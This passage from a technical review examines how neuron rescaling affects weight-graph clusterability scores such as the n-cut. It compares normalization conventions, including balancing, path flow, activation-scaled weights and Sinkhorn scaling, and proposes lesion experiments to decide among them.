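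They trained more than 300 fully connected networks on MNIST and clustered each hidden layer by maximizing modularity. Upstream measures mostly agreed about which neurons belong together, and so did downstream measures, but the two types agreed little with each other. The same split appeared in wider and deeper networks. Much of the agreement among downstream measures existed before training, whereas the agreement among upstream measures emerged during training.

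Normalizing made little difference to the groups, which is indirect evidence that neurons in the same layer of an ordinary trained network don't differ enough in scale to affect the grouping much. With stronger $L_1$ or $L_2$ regularization, though, normalization mattered more for the downstream measures.

Dropout raised modularity the most, although Lange and colleagues had expected it to lower modularity by spreading functions over many neurons. The number of groups hardly changed, but the neurons within each group became near-copies of one another, perhaps so that a copy can replace a neuron that is switched off. Lange and colleagues suggest that this may explain why dropout also made the weight graph more clusterable in Filan's survey. If so, the low n-cuts of the dropout networks partly reflect redundancy, which has little to do with modules in the usual sense.

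### Combining variance with outgoing weights

A neuron's importance also has an upstream and a downstream side. Variance-based pruning removes the neurons whose activations vary least and replaces each with its average activation. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, points out that this method can select different neurons in two networks that compute the same function. He proves that multiplying the variance by the squared norm of the outgoing weights $v_j$ avoids this. Rescaling neuron $j$ by $c$ gives

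$$\mathrm{Var}(c\,h_j)\,\Big\|\frac{v_j}{c}\Big\|^2 = c^2\,\mathrm{Var}(h_j)\cdot\frac{\|v_j\|^2}{c^2} = \mathrm{Var}(h_j)\,\|v_j\|^2,$$

while the variance alone becomes $c^2$ times as large. In the last hidden layer, the product is the average squared change in the outputs when the neuron is replaced with its mean. A neuron that varies a lot but has outgoing weights of 0 scores 0, so the corner-pixel neuron would no longer count.

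To test this, Asiaee rescaled the neurons in the last hidden layer of trained networks by random factors between 0.01 and 100, and checked which half of the neurons each method would keep. He compared this with the half it chose before rescaling, measuring overlap as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. On this measure, two random halves overlap by about a third.

| Network | Variance × squared outgoing norm | Variance | Weight magnitude |
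|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 0.346 | 0.359 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 1.000 | 0.374 | 0.352 |

After rescaling, the neurons chosen by variance or weight magnitude overlapped with those chosen before about as much as expected by chance. In the networks as trained, however, the corrected score had only a small advantage over variance. Asiaee compared the original CIFAR-10 network with pruned versions that kept 75% of the neurons, replacing some of the remaining neurons' activations in both networks with their values on another image. The pruned network predicted the same class as the original in 85.8% of tests when pruned with the corrected score and 85.0% when pruned with variance, a difference that was not statistically significant.

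The proof covers rescaling a neuron, but not rescaling the neurons it feeds. Suppose two neurons each have variance 1. The first has a single outgoing weight of 2, to neuron $A$, and the second has a single outgoing weight of 1, to neuron $B$. Their scores are 4 and 1. Rescaling $A$ by 0.1 turns the weight of 2 into 0.2, so the first score falls to 0.04 and the ranking reverses. This can't happen in Asiaee's experiment, because the last hidden layer feeds only the outputs, whose scale is fixed. In earlier layers, dividing each outgoing weight by the receiving neuron's standard deviation would solve the problem. The score would then be the sum of the squared activation-scaled weights that leave the neuron.

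### The reply from defenders of weights

Activation-based scores are the same for networks that differ only by rescaling, but one network can have many scores, depending on the inputs. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) explain in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that comparisons of activations use a fixed set of inputs, which someone has to choose. Suppose two hidden neurons each copy a different pixel. Their rank correlation is 1 on images where the two pixels are always equal and 0 on images where the pixels are independent, even though the network is the same. A defender of activations can answer that the training data are a natural choice, and that researchers can state which data they used, as they would a normalization convention.

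The choice of data matters most for rare behavior. A neuron that outputs 1 on one image in 10,000 and 0 on the rest has a standard deviation of 0.01, compared with 0.5 for a neuron that outputs 1 on half the images and 0 on the other half. If both have equal outgoing weights to the same neuron, the rare neuron's activation-scaled weight is 50 times smaller. If the dataset contains none of the rare images, the rare neuron disappears from the graph. Someone looking for unusual behavior might want to find this neuron, and they can see its weights without knowing what triggers it.

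The correlation graph can link neurons that are correlated but not connected. It would put the height and shoe-size lanes in one group, although either could be deleted without affecting the other. It is also much denser. For a network with 1,818 neurons, it can have up to 1.65 million edges, compared with just under 400,000 in the weight graph. A graph of activation-scaled weights avoids both problems because it has an edge only where the network has a nonzero weight.

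Finally, activation scores require running the network on data. Hod and colleagues list not needing a dataset as an advantage of the weight graph. Their weight-based groups were about as good as their correlation-based ones, so a defender of weights can question whether the extra data helped. Activation-scaled weights need only one standard deviation per neuron, which is easy to compute when data are available but can't be computed from the weights alone.

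## Where the conventions disagree, and what evidence could decide

Fixed incoming norms, balancing, path flow and activation-scaled weights all give rescaling-equivalent networks the same score, but the four scores of a single network can be far apart, so a researcher who stops scoring raw weights still has to choose among them. The small examples below come from the definitions, not from published experiments. Lesion tests, in which researchers delete neurons and measure the damage, help researchers choose because deleting a neuron has the same effect in every rescaling-equivalent network.

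### Should the size of the outputs matter?

Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden neurons, two outputs and no biases. Each input feeds only its own hidden neuron, and each hidden neuron feeds both outputs equally. All four paths have the same product of weights, $s$. Changing $s$ multiplies both outputs by a constant, called the output gain. Whatever $s$ is, each output depends equally on both hidden neurons.

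Let $A$ be the weight of each edge into a hidden neuron and $B$ the weight of each edge out of one. The best division into two groups puts each hidden neuron with its own input and one of the outputs. The edges between the groups have a total weight of $2B$, and each group has volume $2A + 4B$, so the n-cut is

$$\frac{2B}{A + 2B}.$$

Every other division into two groups scores higher. The n-cut therefore depends only on the ratio $A/B$, which differs between conventions:

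| Convention | $A/B$ | $s = 0.1$ | $s = 1$ | $s = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming norm √2 | $2/s$ | 0.091 | 0.500 | 0.909 |
| Incoming norm 1 | $1/s$ | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.952 |
| Balancing, $p = 2$ | √2 | 0.586 | 0.586 | 0.586 |
| Balancing, $p = 1$ | 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Path flow | 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

With an incoming norm of √2, the network looks very clusterable at $s = 0.1$ and hardly clusterable at $s = 10$. The score also rises with $s$ when the incoming norm is 1, but balancing and path flow each give a score that doesn't depend on $s$. Activation-scaled weights also give 0.586 for every $s$ if the inputs are independent, non-negative and equally variable, and all the weights are positive.

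One can defend a score that depends on the gain, because a network whose outputs are ten times as large computes a different function. Changing the gain changes how confident a classifier's predictions are and what values a regression network predicts.

But neither effect has much to do with how the network divides into parts. If someone multiplies a classifier's outputs by 10, the class with the highest output stays the same for every image, before and after any deletion of hidden neurons. The accuracy drops that Hod and colleagues measured in their lesion tests would therefore be the same at any gain. A score that moves with the gain is moving for a reason that these tests can't detect. (Their output-entropy test does depend on the gain.)

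Training can also raise the gain without changing any prediction. Filan and colleagues trained their classifiers with cross-entropy, a loss that falls as the network assigns more probability to the correct class. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, raising the gain always lowers this loss. Their pruned MNIST networks reached a training accuracy of about 100% without regularization and 96.7% with dropout, so the two groups may well have different gains. If someone rescored them with fixed incoming norms, the difference in gain could explain part of any difference in score.

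The size of that part depends on the shape of the network. Suppose all the weights into a neuron have the same size, and every neuron, including the outputs, has an incoming norm of √2. In the MNIST networks, the ten outputs account for 0.8% of the total edge weight, and a tenfold gain raises this to about 8%. Filan and colleagues also trained networks with the same hidden layers to compute 512 polynomials of two inputs. In those networks, the output layer has 39% of the edge weight, and a tenfold gain raises this to 87%. So the choice of units for the polynomials could largely determine the score.

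Path flow and balancing with $p = 1$ avoid this, but they give every weight matrix the same total, so the MNIST networks' few output weights together count as much as the whole first matrix. A researcher who mainly cares about the hidden layers might prefer the incoming-norm convention, which gives the small output layer less influence.

One could easily test whether the dispute matters in practice by multiplying the output weights and biases of existing trained networks by factors between 0.1 and 10, rescoring the networks with fixed incoming norms, and checking whether their ranking changes. If it doesn't, the choice of constant is mostly harmless for comparing networks of that shape.

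### How much should a nearly useless neuron count?

Suppose an input feeds a hidden neuron with weight 1, and the neuron feeds an output with weight 0.01. Neither the input nor the hidden neuron has any other connections. If the two of them form a group and the output belongs to another group, the conventions give these edges:

| Convention | Edge in | Edge out | Group's term in the n-cut |
|---|---|---|---|
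| Incoming norm √2 | 1.414 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Balancing | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.333 |
| Path flow | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.333 |

With a fixed incoming norm, the pair is an almost perfect module, because almost none of its edge weight leaves the group. Balancing and path flow give it a term of 1/3, the lowest possible value for a group without outputs in a network with one hidden layer.

Path flow shrinks such a neuron's edges more than balancing does, so the two still differ in how much the neuron influences the rest of the clustering. With a fixed incoming norm, two of these weak chains together outweigh a chain whose weights are both 1.

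One reason to count weak neurons is that small weights can carry large signals. If an input drives a neuron's activation to 1,000, an outgoing weight of 0.01 still adds 10 to the next neuron's input. Further training could also strengthen the outgoing connection, and the incoming weights already determine which inputs activate the neuron.

On the other side, Filan and colleagues leave out neurons that have lost all their connections, because such neurons have "no functional role". By the same reasoning, a neuron's edge weights should shrink as its role shrinks, which is what happens under balancing and path flow.

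Some theory also favors shrinking neurons that contribute little to the network's function. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) show that in networks with one hidden layer, neurons with outgoing weights of 0 can greatly change the pattern of hidden activity without changing the function. They also give conditions under which choosing the parameters with the smallest norm removes this ambiguity, so that each hidden feature counts according to its contribution to the function. Balancing with $p = 2$ likewise minimizes the sum of squared weights, but only among networks that differ just by rescaling.

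Path flow makes a neuron's edge weights proportional to its effect, while balancing makes them proportional to the square root of the effect. A researcher could get some evidence about which scaling to use by deleting each hidden neuron in turn, recording the average change in the outputs, and comparing it with the neuron's total edge weight under each convention.

In the last hidden layer, path flow should track how much the outputs change when a neuron is deleted better than balanced edge weight does. Doubling a neuron's outgoing weights doubles both that change and the neuron's path flow, but multiplies its balanced edge weight by only 1.41. However, a small change in the outputs rarely alters the predicted class, so accuracy may fall very little when weak neurons are deleted and steeply when strong ones are. Which quantity better predicts the effect of deletion could therefore depend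 on whether the researcher looks at outputs or accuracy.

### Which changes should leave the score the same?

A score that is unaffected by rescaling can still leave out too much. Rescaling multiplies the weight from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ by $c_j/c_i$, so within a single weight matrix it multiplies each row by one positive number and each column by another. Scaling the rows and columns until their sums reach standard values is one way to cancel these numbers.

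Sinkhorn's theorem guarantees that this is possible for positive matrices. In the version that *A hypercontractive proof of the sharp bound for cancellative pairs* (2026) gives, any positive matrix $K$ with $m$ rows and $k$ columns has positive factors $r_i$ and $s_j$ such that

$$P_{ij} = r_i\,K_{ij}\,s_j$$

has row sums of $1/m$ and column sums of $1/k$. For square matrices, *Matrix scaling, explicit Sinkhorn limits, and arithmetic* (2019) describes how to reach the scaled matrix by alternately scaling the rows and the columns, and notes that the result is unique. If we apply this to the absolute weights of each matrix separately, all rescaling-equivalent networks get the same graph.

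Sinkhorn scaling also gives the same graph to many networks that compute different functions. When we rescale a hidden neuron, the factor on its outgoing weights has to be the reciprocal of the factor on its incoming weights to keep the function the same. Sinkhorn scaling treats the incoming and outgoing weight matrices separately, so it removes any pair of factors, including pairs that change the function.

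The earlier toy network has two lanes, with weights of 4 within lanes and 1 between them. If the second hidden neuron's outgoing weights are divided by 1,000, both outputs depend almost entirely on the first hidden neuron, so the network no longer has two working lanes. Sinkhorn scaling still produces the same graph as it did before the change, and the split into lanes still has an n-cut of 0.4. With path flow, the n-cut of that split rises from 0.4 to 1.10.

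Zeros cause a further problem. *A review of matrix scaling and Sinkhorn's normal form for matrices* (2016) explains that a square matrix with zeros must have *total support* before scaling can make all its row and column sums equal. This means that for every nonzero entry, one can choose a set of nonzero entries that includes it and has exactly one entry in each row and column. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

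fails the condition, because the only such set that includes the top-right entry also includes the 0. Alternate scaling then pushes the top-right entry towards 0, which deletes an edge that the network uses and leaves two separate lanes. Networks with 90% of their weights pruned may often have this problem.

Scaling only one side of each weight matrix does not remove the full effect of neuron rescaling. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* scales each neuron's incoming weights to unit norm, one layer at a time. In a ReLU network, this would remove the receiving neuron's factor $c_j$ but not the sending neuron's factor $c_i$. For example, if a neuron receives two equal weights, rescaling the first sender so that its outgoing weight is divided by 10 changes the normalized weights from 0.71 and 0.71 to 0.10 and 0.995.

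The conventions respond to four kinds of change as follows:

| Change to the network | Incoming norm | Balancing | Path flow | Activation-scaled weights | Sinkhorn scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale a hidden neuron | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Multiply all outputs by 10 | Changes | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Multiply one output by 10 | Changes | Changes | Changes | Same | Same |
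| Divide one hidden neuron's outgoing weights by 1,000 | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes | Same |

Only the first change preserves the function, but a change in the function is not in itself a reason for the score to change. Every score based on the weight graph gives the same value to networks that differ only in their biases or in the signs of their weights (apart from the effect of biases on the incoming norm). A score should be judged by whether the networks to which it gives the same value are equally modular.

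Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, points to research on comparing neural representations in which a measure's scientific meaning depends partly on which changes leave it the same. Two standards used in some of this research are that a measure should respond to changes that matter for the function and stay the same under changes that don't. Sinkhorn scaling meets the second standard for rescaling but fails the first because it hides the loss of a lane.

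Lesion tests can help decide whether the score should respond to each of the remaining changes. Multiplying all of a classifier's outputs by 10 doesn't affect its accuracy after any lesion, so the score should stay the same. After the division by 1,000, deleting the second hidden neuron does almost no damage, so the score should be allowed to change.

Choosing a convention is harder when a single output is multiplied by a constant. In a classifier, this can change which class the network predicts, but in a regression network that predicts a length and a weight, it may only convert the length from metres to centimetres. Activation-scaled weights seem better for this kind of regression network, and balancing or path flow for classifiers.

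### Shuffled copies are not a neutral baseline

Karasan also warns about comparisons with shuffled data. The study examines a common method for deciding how many independent directions in a language model's activations are more than noise. The method computes the variance along each principal direction, shuffles each coordinate separately across words to break the correlations, and keeps the leading directions whose variance exceeds that of the shuffled data.

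Rotating the coordinates and adjusting the neighboring weights doesn't change the model's function or the observed variances, but it can change the variances after shuffling. Suppose all the variance lies along one coordinate. Shuffling that coordinate doesn't change its variance, so the method keeps no directions. After a 45-degree rotation, the variance is split between two coordinates. Shuffling them separately breaks the correlation between them, so the largest variance in the shuffled data drops to about half, and the method keeps one direction.

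In a test on four small language models, such rotations changed the number of directions for 1,141 of 1,200 passages. The observed variances were the same apart from rounding error, so the change came from the baseline. Using 200 shuffles instead of 50 hardly reduced the instability.

Karasan's experiments concern rotated activations, so their numerical results don't apply to rescaled weights, but the same reasoning applies to the shuffle test for clusterability. Filan's shuffled copies keep each layer's exact set of weights, and rescaling changes that set. Running 5,000 shuffles instead of 50 would estimate the p-value more precisely, but the p-value would still depend just as much on the scale of the neurons.

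A researcher could check this directly by making several randomly rescaled copies of one trained network and computing a p-value for each. If the researcher normalizes before shuffling, the p-values should match, up to sampling error. If the researcher shuffles first, the differences between the p-values would show how much the usual test depends on scale.

### A well-defined score may still not be valid

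A score is *well-defined* with respect to rescaling if it gives all rescaling-equivalent networks the same value. It is *valid* if it tracks what researchers want to know, here whether groups of neurons do separable jobs. The path-norm is well-defined but does not measure modularity. Kutomanov makes a similar distinction between a canonical form, which can show that two networks are essentially the same, and a measure of how far apart two different networks are.

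A network can have modular connections without having specialized modules. Béna (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built networks from two dense sub-networks that had to communicate to solve a task, and varied the number of connections between them. The sub-networks specialized only when these connections were extremely sparse, and even a moderate number of connections left their functions entangled. Three measures of specialization, based on weight masks, retraining and correlations, gave qualitatively similar results.

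The n-cut has no such threshold. Suppose two groups of equal size have every possible connection within each group and a fraction $p$ of the possible connections between them, all with equal weights. The n-cut is then $2p/(1+p)$, which falls smoothly from 0.67 at $p = 0.5$ to 0.18 at $p = 0.1$ and 0.02 at $p = 0.01$. Béna's evidence suggests that even a fall as large as the one from 0.67 to 0.18 need not bring any specialization.

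Functions can also be separable when no grouping of neurons separates them. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained recurrent networks, which feed their hidden activity back into themselves, on 11 cognitive tasks. They then looked for a *double dissociation* between two of the tasks, meaning that deleting one part of the network harms performance on the first task but not the second, while deleting another part does the reverse. One task was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other was to report which of two stimuli was stronger.

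In networks with the tanh activation function, deleting sets of neurons produced no double dissociation (a score of 0.00). Saha and colleagues then deleted subspaces, which are combinations of activity spread over many neurons. The score rose to 0.37 for perpendicular subspaces and 0.47 when the subspaces could meet at other angles. No grouping of neurons would reveal this separation, however the edges are weighted.

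This may be less of a problem for ReLU networks. In networks with softplus, a smooth relative of the ReLU, deleting sets of neurons gave a score of 0.59, and using subspaces instead raised it only to between 0.70 and 0.73. Searching for subspaces in a ReLU network would also reintroduce the scale problem, because rescaling neurons generally changes which subspaces are perpendicular.

Scores that rescaling can't change may still differ between networks that compute the same function. Theiss and colleagues list other changes that preserve the function, including duplicate neurons and groups of neurons whose effects cancel. Suppose a network has two separate lanes, each with one input, one hidden neuron and one output, and all weights equal to 1. Its n-cut is 0. Add two hidden neurons that both read both inputs with weight 1. The first feeds both outputs with weight 1 and the second feeds both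 with weight −1. The two new neurons cancel, so the function stays the same. But if each lane is assigned one of them, the n-cut of the division into lanes rises to 0.67 under balancing with $p = 1$ and to 0.8 under path flow.

The higher score is reasonable if it is meant to describe the network's mechanism. Deleting one lane together with its new neuron would leave the other new neuron with nothing to cancel it, so the remaining lane's output would be wrong. The score is wrong as a description of the function, because each output still depends on only one input.

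Karasan's requirement that a measurement stay the same under every function-preserving change applies only to measurements of the function. Researchers who study clusterability usually want to divide a network into parts, so they need a measurement of the mechanism. Rescaling must still leave such a score unchanged, because it doesn't change the result of any lesion. Adding a cancelling pair does change lesion results, so a mechanistic score is allowed to change when one is added.

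### The missing experiment

To choose between the conventions, someone would have to rescore the same trained networks under each one and check the results against lesion tests. The closest published comparison appears to be by Hod and colleagues, who ran lesion tests on weight-based and correlation-based groups but did not vary the scaling of the neurons.

Their averages also show how much the result can depend on the network. They compared the damage from deleting each group with the average from deleting random groups of the same size, on a scale where 1 means equal damage. In fully connected MNIST networks, clustering the whole network by weights gave 1.12 and by correlations gave 0.88. In the VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, the order reversed, with 0.68 for weights and 0.93 for correlations, so an experiment on a single architecture would not be enough.

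Other studies come close. *Activation Functions* (2020) compares activation functions using four-group n-cuts computed with two kinds of edge weight. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* measures a module's isolation as its internal weight divided by the sum of its internal and external weight. This measure uses raw weights, so rescaling changes it. The paper separately checks the modules against correlations between activations.

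The networks in Filan's survey would be a good starting point, because they cover four kinds of regularization, with and without pruning. The new study should keep any runs with n-cuts near 0 instead of retraining them, since balancing would show whether differences in neuron scale caused those scores. The study could then proceed in four steps:

1. Score every network with raw weights, fixed incoming norms, balancing, path flow and activation-scaled weights, normalizing the shuffled copies in the same way.
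2. Compare how each convention ranks the networks, and check whether findings such as the effect of dropout survive.
3. Compare the groups themselves. Since k-means starts at random, the differences between conventions have to be larger than the differences between repeated runs with one convention.
4. Delete each group and measure the damage, using random groups of the same size and layer as controls.

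The last step needs a task with known parts. Filan's images with two digits side by side would work if the network had to name each digit separately instead of adding them. A group that handles the left digit should then be necessary for naming the left digit but not the right one. Testing for this double dissociation is stricter than measuring the drop in overall accuracy, as Hod and colleagues did, because a group can be important to a network without handling a separate part of the task.

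If all the conventions rank the networks similarly and find similar groups, researchers can keep using raw weights for ordinary trained networks and normalize only when training with a clusterability penalty. If the groups differ and one convention's groups dissociate more cleanly, that would be a good reason to adopt that convention. Lange and colleagues found that grouping neurons by their inputs gave strikingly different clusters from grouping them by their effects, which is some reason to expect differences even without scale problems.

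The score may also fail to predict which networks have separable parts, whichever convention is used. The n-cut would then be a poor guide to function even after normalization, and researchers would do better to use lesions to search for modules directly.
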